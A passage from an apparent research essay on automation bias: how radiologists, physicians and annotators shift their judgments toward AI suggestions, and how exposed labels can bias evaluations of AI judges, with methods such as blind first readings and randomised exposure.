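In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI's mistakes were real, but the researchers selected many images on which it had made one.

For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Treated as a switch rate, this drop is about 0.45. Baltay and colleagues' point about missed findings may apply here, since the reader has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

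However, readers did better with the AI on the 14 normal mammograms where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

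Everyone read without AI first. Both results would also appear if the readers had become less willing to call women back for tests by the second round, so some of the fall from 71% to 39% may not be due to the AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. In the first session they read one set of scans with AI and the other without, and in the second they swapped the sets. Ten of the scans had an AI false alarm. Two senior neuroradiologists provided the reference answers, because the definitive test was available for only one patient.

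Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly free of aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant, and among the most experienced it stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers. The AI also helped inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its marks.

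Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. They would be deferring to the AI out of legal caution rather than trust or laziness. If such deference is common, labels from routine care may partly record what doctors consider legally safe to write down.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A radiologist could make a decision first and look at the AI's suggestion afterwards. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, compared the two orders. They took an AI's recommendations for 200 mammograms and secretly moved 30% of them by one BI-RADS category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how six breast radiologists responded:

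- When they saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%.
- When they gave their own rating first, they changed a right rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%.

Deciding first therefore gave the final ratings little or no protection, and the comparison may overstate that protection. The 36% can include readers who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas the 34% includes only actual changes. The 180 cases also include any in which the first rating was already wrong, so the switch rate among correct first ratings was probably above 34%. But an evaluator who records the first rating before revealing the AI's recommendation still has a label made without exposure to it, even if the radiologist then changes the rating.

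Adding heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, cut both figures to about 17%. In the fact-checking experiments, by contrast, written explanations discouraged people from examining the evidence. A heatmap at least directs the radiologist to a place on the image. However, the radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

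### Planted errors and real ones

Sánchez warns against using Dratsch and colleagues' figures as estimates for clinical practice, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a deployed system's would be, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists could defer less or more in clinical practice than they did in the study.

The effect could be weaker in clinical practice because radiologists may examine an image more carefully when a patient's health depends on it. The experiment also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, partly to build trust, whereas hospital staff might hear about a new system's failures before they start using it.

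On the other hand, readers have many chances to notice the mistakes of a system that is wrong on 30% of images, but they may trust one that is wrong on 1% so much that they stop looking for its mistakes. Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people also miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' test had cancer, compared with about 0.4% of North American women who attend screening.

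Planted errors can also fall on images that people find easy, whereas an AI's own errors tend to fall on hard ones. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers working alone cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms on which the AI raised a false alarm. Readers who would have made the same mistake alone already agree with the AI, so it has no answer to change. But those who would have been right are probably less sure than they would be on easy images, and so easier to persuade.

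Exposed labels can mislead an evaluator even when the error rate is low. Suppose an AI disagrees with unexposed radiologists on 3% of images. A switch rate of 0.37 would change only about 1% of the labels, which would hardly matter to someone training a model on them. But anyone using those labels to test the AI would miss 37% of the disagreements.

With a real AI, the share of changed labels can be modest. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw an AI's output. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. That total includes all the readings in which the resident and the AI already agreed, so 9.7% is not the rate at which residents switched to the AI's category when they disagreed with it.

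### Wrong advice from language models

Newer experiments give doctors advice from language models instead of marks on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, begun in June 2025, in which researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free advice on six written cases or advice with serious mistakes in three of them. Sánchez reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Graders still found that the physicians who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which advice each physician had received.

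The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Like the mammography experiment, it also had no group without access to advice, so the difference between its two groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also had no unaided group, but their design rules out differences in difficulty between cases. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked. Each report came in two versions, one with a right estimate of the cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Twenty residents each saw one version of every report, chosen at random. They assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy:

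| | Category right, with right / wrong estimate | Next step right, with right / wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 early-stage residents | 57.3% / 38.7% | 77.3% / 45.3% |
| 10 advanced residents | 88.0% / 85.3% | 90.7% / 89.3% |

Applying the earlier formula to the gaps gives early-stage residents average switch rates of about 0.19 on the category and 0.32 on the next step. A suggestion's influence can therefore depend on which question the evaluator asks, even when the same person answers both about the same case. When the fictional patient had cancer and the estimate wrongly suggested a low risk, these residents chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

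For advanced residents, the implied rates are close to zero. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was also low, at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage group. But the task may have made the errors unusually easy to spot. The residents read descriptions of the findings instead of images, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knows what the terms in a report imply could see that they didn't fit. A mammogram leaves more room for doubt, and in Pesapane and colleagues' study, suggestions that were off by a single category still misled the most experienced radiologists.

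Doctors sometimes follow a model too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 therefore closed only about a ninth of the gap to the model's own score, although the confidence interval allows for almost half. The physicians had to write their own questions for GPT-4, and some may not have asked useful ones. An expert who consults a chatbot privately may therefore be less exposed to the model's answer than one whose labelling form displays it.

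### A dataset that starts from the model's boxes

The same influence can enter the training data for medical AI. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the National Medical Center in Seoul for finding signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A model draws boxes around possible lesions on a photograph of the retina. An ophthalmologist deletes, adjusts or adds boxes, and the researchers retrain the model on the result. Over eight rounds, the dataset grew from 81 images to 481.

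After the first 81 images, 60% of the model's boxes matched no lesion in the test labels, and the model missed 83% of the lesions. After the last round, 45% of its boxes were still wrong, and it missed 57% of the lesions. Anyone who accepts a false box turns it into a training example, which may lead the next version to draw more like it.

Two ophthalmologists who helped write the paper compared the two methods on 36 images. For each image, one started from the model's boxes and the other started with none. They swapped roles between two groups of images so that neither a faster doctor nor an easier set would favour one method. Starting from the model's boxes did not save significant time, but it led to significantly more confirmed lesions. Most of the net increase was in microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to miss.

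Kim, Chang and colleagues consider this an improvement in quality, and many of the extra lesions may well be real. But the comparison counted how many boxes the ophthalmologists confirmed, not how many were correct, so a false box that someone accepted would count as a gain. In a separate test on public images, a related version of the model performed worse on microaneurysms than on the two other main types of lesion, so its suggestions may have been least reliable for the lesions whose count rose. To determine whether the extra lesions are real, ophthalmologists who had not seen the boxes would have to examine the disputed spots.

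The researchers warn that clinicians may anchor on a confident but wrong prediction because review always begins with the model's boxes. They call for a study of how often this happens, especially with microaneurysms. For now, the system makes boxes quick to delete and requires a second clinician for flagged cases, though a convincing false box may never be flagged.

The model's test scores are also at risk. The test images came from a dataset that the ophthalmologists curated on the same labelling platform. If they also started from the model's boxes on those images, the true rates of wrong boxes and missed lesions are even higher than the published ones.

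### Rules on independent reference readings

Medical researchers have long recognised this problem with diagnostic tests in general. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors must state whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the results of the test under evaluation. The checklist requires only disclosure, so authors can comply even if the assessors knew the results, as long as they report it.

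Reviewers who use QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the quality of such studies, check whether experts interpreted the reference standard without knowing the test's result. A "no" counts toward a high risk of bias. The review of brain-scan studies mentioned earlier excluded one study on the same principle.

Elnaeem (2026) writes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight. A clinician often provides this oversight by reviewing the AI's output and deciding whether to accept it, much like dependent verification at a statistical office. This may protect the patient, but the resulting label has been exposed to the model's output.

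## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Four of the six main experiments collected unexposed labels, and in all four the exposed labels were closer to the model's. The researchers measured different things, so it is hard to say which group moved furthest. The grades for search results come from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), which compared NIST's four procedures.

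| Who labelled | What they saw | Unexposed labels? | Truth known? | Size of the shift | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics students (Berzak and colleagues) | A parser's analysis, source hidden | Yes, but a second student had reviewed them | No | Parsers' scores rose from 82% to 88–89% | 0.32–0.39 for parses, 0.49 for tags |
| Crowd workers (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) | GPT-4's themes | Yes | No | Majorities chose 81–87% of GPT-4's themes, up from 40% | 0.68–0.78 for majorities, unknown for individuals |
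| NIST assessors (Upadhyay and colleagues) | A model's grade | Yes, but on other topics | No | Per-topic tau of 0.72 instead of 0.62 | Unknown |
| Non-specialist fact-checkers (Jain and colleagues) | Quotations, explanation and verdict | Yes | Yes | Agreement with the assistant rose from 58% to 74% | Just under 0.40 |
| Online participants (*Bias in the Loop*) | An emissions figure "according to the AI" | No | Yes | They approved 18–69% of wrong figures, depending on the error | At most 0.18–0.69 |
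| Radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | A BI-RADS category | No | Yes | Accuracy was 37–60 points lower with wrong suggestions | 0.37–0.60, on strong assumptions |

If the exposed and unexposed labels cover the same items, the switch rate follows from their agreement with the model:

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{exposed}} - A_{\text{unexposed}}}{1 - A_{\text{unexposed}}}.$$

The switch rate is a net figure. If agreement rises from 80% to 88%, for example, the switch rate is 0.40. But if seeing the model's answer also led experts to abandon 2% of the answers they would have shared with it, then they switched to the model's answer in 48% of the cases where they would have disagreed.

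Most of the individual rates fall between 0.3 and 0.5, but that may be a coincidence. The fact-checking rate, for example, covers only sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. None of the six experiments measured how readily people follow a current model. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, the parsers are older, and in the last two rows the researchers chose the suggestions themselves.

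The rise in tau for the NIST assessors can't be converted into a switch rate, and the topics differed between the two conditions. The published grade counts are another reason for caution. Among passages that passed the filter, assessors graded on average 0.28 points lower than the model when they couldn't see its grade and 0.25 points lower when they could. A switch rate of one third in both directions would have narrowed the gap to about 0.19. Either the difference in topics hid the change, or assessors followed the model more readily in one direction than the other.

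### An unaided reading for radiologists

The mammography experiment had no unaided readings, but a study of chest X-rays did. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 images four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first time, they worked alone. In the other sessions they saw "normal" or "abnormal" from a supposed AI system, and the researchers had made it wrong for 12 images. The last two columns are the switch rates implied by the published error rates:

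| Condition | Cancers missed when AI said "normal" | False alarms when AI said "abnormal" | Switch rate toward "normal" | Switch rate toward "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% | – | – |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 |

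These rates are rough because they come from five radiologists, four images with a missed cancer and eight with a false alarm, and everyone read without AI first. But the same people read the same images both times, so differences in reader skill or image difficulty can't explain the change.

Bernstein and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that used separate groups of readers. On cancers that a detection program had missed, 46% of readings were right without the program and 21% with it, which gives a switch rate of about 0.54.

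The direction of the effect differs between studies. False alarms misled the chest radiologists more than missed cancers did, whereas Taib and colleagues' mammography readers made fewer mistakes on false alarms with AI. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the two switch rates from one study show how much another model's "pass" will sway experts compared with its "fail".

### Whether expertise protects

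The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from studies that gave the same task to people with different amounts of it. The clearest of these are medical. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations that they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Each group had only two readers. Kim and colleagues found no shift toward false alarms among their most experienced readers of brain scans, but the study had only three such readers.

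Accuracy on wrong suggestions exaggerates this protection, because experienced people are right more often even without suggestions. Suppose a novice would be right on 50% of images unaided and a specialist on 80%, and both switch to 40% of the wrong suggestions they would have disagreed with. When the suggestions are wrong, the novice is right 30% of the time and the specialist 48%, although they are equally easy to sway.

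Long experience is not enough to protect readers from an AI's errors. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years of experience, yet they caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they read with it than without it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI (0.44 instead of 0.47), so they may also have searched a little less.

Confidence about the particular item may protect people from the AI's errors more than seniority does. The chest radiologists almost never missed the four cancers when working alone, and they gave up about 31% of those correct decisions after seeing the AI's wrong answer. On the normal images, where about half of their unaided decisions were wrong, they gave up 71% of the correct ones. The AI's errors were missed cancers in the first set and false alarms in the second, so this comparison can't show that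 confidence made the difference. But people in the lie-detection experiment also switched less when they were sure of their own guess.

Outside medicine, Berzak and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which anchors influenced experts, though less than they influenced participants in the original experiments. An evaluator who hires specialists can expect their labels to shift less on items they know well, but has no grounds to assume they won't shift at all.

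### Whether it matters that the source is AI

People follow suggestions about as much whether or not they know that an AI made them. The linguists didn't know where the annotations came from, and their switch rates were as high as those of people who knew they were seeing AI output. Telling the crowd workers that the themes came from AI made little difference. In the experiment with physicians that Sánchez reviews, the source named for the wrong advice also made little difference.

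There is some evidence that people are more critical of an AI's opinion than of a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI. But an AI's mistakes may look different from a colleague's and be easier to spot. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

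Keeping a record of the AI's result also seems to matter. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result. They also missed fewer cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant. People may be reluctant to leave evidence that they overruled a system that turned out to be right. A company that stores the judge's mark beside each expert's could create the same pressure.

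None of the six experiments included a group that was told the same suggestion was random, so they can't show how much of the shift is anchoring and how much is deference.

### Whether a stronger display increases the shift

Making a suggestion more prominent has a modest effect on whether people accept it. Themes were most likely to be accepted by all five crowd workers when the interface had already highlighted them, but the share accepted by a majority barely changed.

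Adding reasons to a verdict seems to matter more. On sentences that the fact-checking assistant got wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence had an implied switch rate of about 0.14, compared with about 0.30 for those who saw its verdict with quotations and an explanation. Quotations without a verdict did no detectable harm.

Marking a place on an image may have the opposite effect. Heatmaps roughly halved the influence of wrong recommendations on Pesapane and colleagues' readers, and boxes reduced the share of cancers that Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists missed when the AI had called the image normal. The second result is surprising because those images had no boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for the unmarked ones. In both studies, though, the version with marks came last,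 so practice could explain the improvement.

On this evidence, an expert who reads the judge's written critique is probably at greater risk than one who sees only its "pass" or "fail".

### Whether conceptual errors pass more easily than slips

Reviewers of emissions figures missed rule-breaking values far more often than misspelt numbers, but without an unexposed group we can't tell how much the suggestions contributed to this.

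The linguists' data provide a better test, because another pair of students had annotated the same sentences without a parser. The published counts and agreement rates imply that reviewers approved roughly 60% of the tags on which both programs differed from the human-based standard in the same way, but only about 45% of those on which one program differed alone. Blind rankers were evenly split on the shared differences and usually considered the others mistakes. So reviewers accepted plain errors less readily than defensible answers they might not have chosen themselves. For heads and relations, the figures are also compatible with equal approval rates for both kinds of difference.

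When NIST assessors checked citations, seeing GPT-4o's label similarly did not reduce the largest disagreements. Together, the studies suggest that reviewers correct plausible errors less often than obvious ones. This is a particular problem with strong models, because their remaining mistakes are less likely to be typing errors.

### The objection that assisted labels are more accurate

So far, "contaminated" has meant "different from what the expert would have said alone". Someone who trusts the model could object to the word:

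1. The evaluator wants to know how many answers are really acceptable, not how many an expert would accept.
2. Unaided experts make mistakes.
3. A good model's answer corrects more of these mistakes than it causes.
4. Exposed labels are therefore nearer the truth than unexposed ones.
5. Labels that are nearer the truth give a better estimate.

It would follow that evaluators should prefer exposed labels, and that calling them contaminated assumes the unaided expert is right.

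For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. The model graded the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model's grade.

The third premise is true of some tasks. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers found 88.5% of abnormalities with AI and 54.2% without it, and also cleared more of the normal cases with AI. Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists were right on 86.2% of images when they worked alone and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, counting only images whose AI recommendations were unaltered. But blind rankers preferred the human-based parses, and practised fact-checkers did worse with the assistant's full output than without it. The premise should hold more often as models improve, so the answer to the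 objection shouldn't depend on the model being bad.

### Same experts, different judges

The company's own numbers can support the objection. Unexposed experts would pass 70% of the answers, the judge passes 80%, and exposed experts with a switch rate of 0.5 pass 75%. If 74% of the answers are in fact acceptable, the exposed estimate is off by 1 point and the unexposed estimate by 4. With 500 labels, the interval from exposed labels contains the true rate about 88% of the time, compared with 42% for the interval from unexposed labels.

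If the judge is instead too harsh and passes only 60%, while the answers, experts and switch rate stay the same, exposed experts pass 65%. Exposure then increases the error from 4 points to 9.

Write $T$ for the true pass rate. The error of the exposed estimate is then

$$(1-s)(\bar Y - T) + s(\bar J - T),$$

a weighted average of the experts' own error and the judge's. With the lenient judge, the errors are −4 and +6 points and largely cancel. With the harsh judge, they are −4 and −14 and add up. At this switch rate, exposure improves the estimate only if the judge's pass rate is between 70% and 86%. To know whether it is, the company would need to know the true pass rate, which is what it hired the experts to help find.

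Even in the favourable case, individual labels may be less accurate. Suppose experts and judge are always right when they agree. With a true rate of 74%, the judge could be right and the experts wrong on 6% of all answers, and the reverse on 12%. Unexposed experts would then mislabel 6% of the answers. If they switched on half of their disagreements with the judge, they would mislabel 9%, because they would correct 3 points of their own mistakes and adopt 6 points of the judge's. Their average would be closer to 74% only because more of the mistakes would cancel out.

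### More accurate labels that still favour the judge

Suppose the objector is right about everything up to the fourth premise. Suppose also that experts are wrong on 10% of answers and two judges, A and B, are wrong on 8% each, with no two of them wrong about the same answer. When the experts label without seeing model outputs, each judge disagrees with them on 18% of answers, so the company correctly concludes that the two judges are equally good.

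The company then shows its experts A's marks. They adopt the mark in 50% of the cases where A is right and they would have been wrong, and in 30% of the cases where A is wrong and they would have been right. These are close to the rates for the fact-checkers who saw an explanation and a verdict. The error rate of the experts' labels falls from 10% to 7.4%.

A and B are equally accurate, but A now disagrees with the labels on 10.6% of answers and B on 15.4%, so A appears nearly 5 points better. Similarly, the two parsers were practically tied until Berzak and colleagues scored them against labels made by correcting one parser's output.

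This is why the fifth premise fails. Whether a label is good enough depends on its use, and when labels are used to compare or correct judges, the pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number. Experts' own errors counted against both judges equally, but the errors they copied from A count in A's favour, as do the corrections they made with A's help. The same labels might be the better choice for training a model, if the copied errors aren't too systematic.

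Even so, unexposed labels can be wrong. In the 74% example, they give an estimate 4 points too low, and collecting more of them won't fix that. An evaluator who wants the truth needs a better standard than ordinary expert opinion, such as a biopsy result or a panel with more time and evidence. Jain and colleagues warn that such standards will become harder to obtain as models approach or surpass the experts who supply them.

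### Unaided or assisted experts as the target

An evaluator may legitimately want labels that experts gave after seeing the model's output. For example, a hospital that plans to give every radiologist an AI system might want to know how many women the radiologists will call back once they have it. In that case, the readings they make with the system are the correct labels to use, and the prediction-powered estimate is right on average.

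The hospital has to declare that target, including which model the radiologists saw and how it displayed its answers, since both can change the labels. The two judges above produced pass rates of 75% and 65% from the same answers and the same experts. If the company reported 75% this year, then changed its judge and reported 65% next year, readers would think its chatbot had become much worse.

An estimate for assisted experts also isn't enough to work out the pass rate of unaided ones. If the judge passes 80% of items and experts who see its marks pass 75%, unaided experts could pass 72.9% (at a switch rate of 0.3) or 67.5% (at 0.6). A company can't use the estimate to argue that independent experts have confirmed the judge's marks.

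For some questions, the unaided label is the only sensible target. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If the company wants to know whether customers find an answer polite, a customer who changes their mind after reading the judge's output hasn't corrected an error. Interpretive coding is less clear-cut, because a model may identify a theme that readers overlooked. But *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* argues that researchers who treat the resulting agreement as a sign of quality must be confident that the model's interpretation is more correct than people's, which is hard to establish on subjective tasks.

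## Collecting unexposed labels and making use of exposed ones

The simplest way to collect an unexposed label is to record the expert's verdict before showing them the judge's mark. The evaluator can then reveal the mark and save any revised verdict separately.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators for Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, labelled short texts in 11 languages for what they imply about the speaker, such as age or diet. To reduce anchoring, the annotators made their own judgments before seeing any model output. As with the codebook for the school plans, a model could still influence the labels indirectly, because language experts used GPT-4o's summaries of earlier labels when they rewrote the guidelines.

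### The order of human and machine judgment

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the order matters. In the study, 150 Spanish participants judged three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw the verdict of a fictitious AI, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

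A random half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict. The others began by confirming or changing the AI's verdict, then gave their own judgment with the verdict no longer on the screen. The table shows how many were right about the case that the AI got wrong:

| | Own judgment first | AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with no AI verdict on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
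| Decision to confirm or change the AI's verdict | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first did not protect these participants' final decisions, just as it did not protect those of the radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing an AI's recommendation. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the AI's verdict, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%, so the first answer is the one to keep.

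Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong verdict when they confirmed or changed it. The others who got the case wrong chose "medium", so many people probably moved only part of the way. Dietz overstates this result in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* by citing it as evidence of blind agreement with an AI. But an evaluator who looked only for exact copies of the AI's verdict would have missed much of its influence.

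In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. On the three cases the AI got wrong, people who had already seen its verdict gave ratings about 10 points closer to that verdict than people who had not. After both groups had seen the verdicts, they were again about equally accurate.

Showing experts the AI's answer after they have given their own can still be worthwhile if the aim is a good decision. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. The most accurate participants were those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. A company could use the expert's first verdict to evaluate its AI judge and the second to decide how to handle an individual answer.

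It is safest to reveal the judge's marks only after an expert has finished the whole batch. An expert who sees the judge's mark after every answer will soon learn what the judge tends to penalise, and may start to penalise it too.

### Randomising what experts see

To measure how much its interface sways people, the company has to show the judge's mark on a random subset of answers and hide it on the rest. Suppose it does this with 500 answers, showing the mark on 250. In the running example, experts would agree with the judge on 91% of the answers with a visible mark and 82% of the others, which implies a switch rate of 0.5. This estimate would be rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, because it rests on about 23 disagreements in the first group and 45 in the second.

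That is too imprecise to correct old estimates. Suppose the company has an earlier estimate of 75% from exposed labels. Reversing the bias formula gives 70% if the switch rate is 0.5, 74% if it is 0.2, and 63% if it is 0.7. The calculation also assumes that experts follow mistaken passes and mistaken fails equally often. The 250 labels with hidden marks would give 70%, plus or minus 5.1 points, without that assumption.

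A measured switch rate is more useful for choosing between interfaces, such as one that shows the judge's reasons and one that shows only its mark. A company can also use the rate to detect that its usual labelling process is unsafe.

Seeing the marks on some answers may also affect how an expert labels the others, as may have happened to the crowd workers who saw GPT-4's themes. The company can avoid this by randomly choosing which experts see the marks, instead of which answers show them, but it then needs more experts because some are stricter than others. If it only wants unexposed labels, each expert can label all the answers with hidden marks before seeing any marks.

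For every label, the company should record what the expert saw on the screen, including the version of the judge, its mark, and any score or reasons. When an expert changes a label, the system should add a new entry and keep the old one. The company also needs to record the probability that each answer would be chosen for labelling, since the methods below depend on it. NIST's codes for its 2024 grades are a good example to follow.

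### What unaided labelling costs

The company's experts would need 50 hours to write 300 unexposed labels at ten minutes each. Correcting a model's labels is sometimes faster.

Dietz argues that quality suffers too. People find it hard to sum up a long answer in one score, and they may overlook relevant details or interpret the instructions differently. They also change their standards as they go, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift" in 2024. Some criteria only become clear once people have seen particular outputs, so an expert might fail the first answer for something they would accept in the two hundredth. Practice answers would help experts settle their criteria beforehand, and giving each expert the answers in a random order would help keep drift from affecting one system's answers more than another's.

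Dietz instead proposes that experts decide which pieces of information, known as nuggets, matter for each request, and that a model check which answers contain them. Evaluators have used nuggets for more than two decades, but language models make checking answers for them much cheaper.

This saves experts from repetitive reading, and if they write the nuggets before seeing any model's list, they can't copy it. But a model may match more generously than people do, as one did in the 2025 TREC track, so the company would still need experts to match a random sample without seeing the model's matches. Dietz and colleagues are also developing tools that link known nuggets to new responses in advance, to spare people from repeatedly reading similar responses. If a model makes those links, experts who rely on them are exposed to model output again.

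### Why reviewing only the disagreements favours the judge

Many evaluators save effort by re-examining only the items on which expert and judge disagree. Suppose experts label 500 answers without seeing the judge's marks and disagree with the judge on 90. A senior panel reviews those 90 and sides with the judge on 30, so the judge's agreement with the labels rises from 82% to 88%. The review could not have lowered this figure, because the panel never looked at the 410 answers on which the experts and the judge agreed. If it would have overturned the labels on 20 of those, the judge's agreement with the panel across all 500 answers is 84%.

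Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, and they argued about it in the 1990s when evaluating DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The usual reference was a laboratory culture, which missed some infections. Green, Black and Johnson explain that when a new test is more sensitive than the reference, the real infections that only the new test finds count as its mistakes. Researchers therefore ran further tests on the disputed specimens and reclassified the confirmed cases as infected.

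Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis overestimates a test's accuracy, even if a perfect test resolves every disagreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) likewise found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, now advises against the practice. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an invented example with 220 people:

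| New test | Older test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Researchers then give the other nine a perfect test, which matches the new test for eight of them. If they revise the older test's results accordingly, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test seems to find 45 of 46 cases. It actually finds 44 of 51, because both tests are wrong about seven of the people on whom they agree, and nobody rechecked those people. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement, because only the results on which the tests disagree can change.

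The FDA's remedy is to check at least some of the agreements as well. For example, the company's panel could review all 90 disagreements and 82 of the 410 agreements, chosen at random. The panel would be checking one agreement in five, so each one it overturned would count as five. If it overturned four, the company would correctly estimate that 20 of the agreements were wrong.

Exposure makes this problem worse. When an expert copies a mistake from the judge, the two agree, so a panel that reviews only disagreements will miss the mistake. In the running example with a switch rate of 0.5, 9% of the labels are copied mistakes. In the remaining disagreements, the expert kept their own label after seeing the judge's, so the panel would find little to correct and the estimate would stay near 75%.

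In the AI paper *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a classifier scored 0.950 when reviewers settled only cases where an annotator disagreed with it. The score fell to 0.900 after the researchers added a second annotator and decided in advance to review every disagreement among the two annotators and the classifier. The second annotator also saw longer outputs, so the new rule may not explain the whole drop. About 80 of the 97 items were unanimous and received no further review, and the researchers decline to call the final labels independent of the classifier.

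*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also presents such figures cautiously. People re-examined benchmark items on which an AI judge had disagreed with the official label, and the paper describes the corrected scores as a sensitivity analysis, not as new measures of accuracy.

Evaluators can review more disagreements than agreements if they adjust for the imbalance when scoring. Duolingo's annotators relabelled about two texts on which a model disagreed with the original label for every one on which it agreed. On the relabelled texts, the best of four models had an F1 of 0.44 for identifying child speakers. On a larger set that combined the new labels with the original labels for the remaining texts, F1 exceeded 0.7. The relabelled texts contain too many difficult cases, while the larger set includes many labels that nobody rechecked. Weighting each relabelled text by the inverse of its chance of selection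 would give a fairer score.

### Three layers of labels

Exposed labels can still be useful alongside a smaller number of unexposed ones. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, provide a method for combining them, although they designed it for ordinary human error. It extends the design-based supervised learning of Egami and colleagues to data with three nested layers:

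- A model scores every item.
- People label a random sample of the items, possibly with mistakes.
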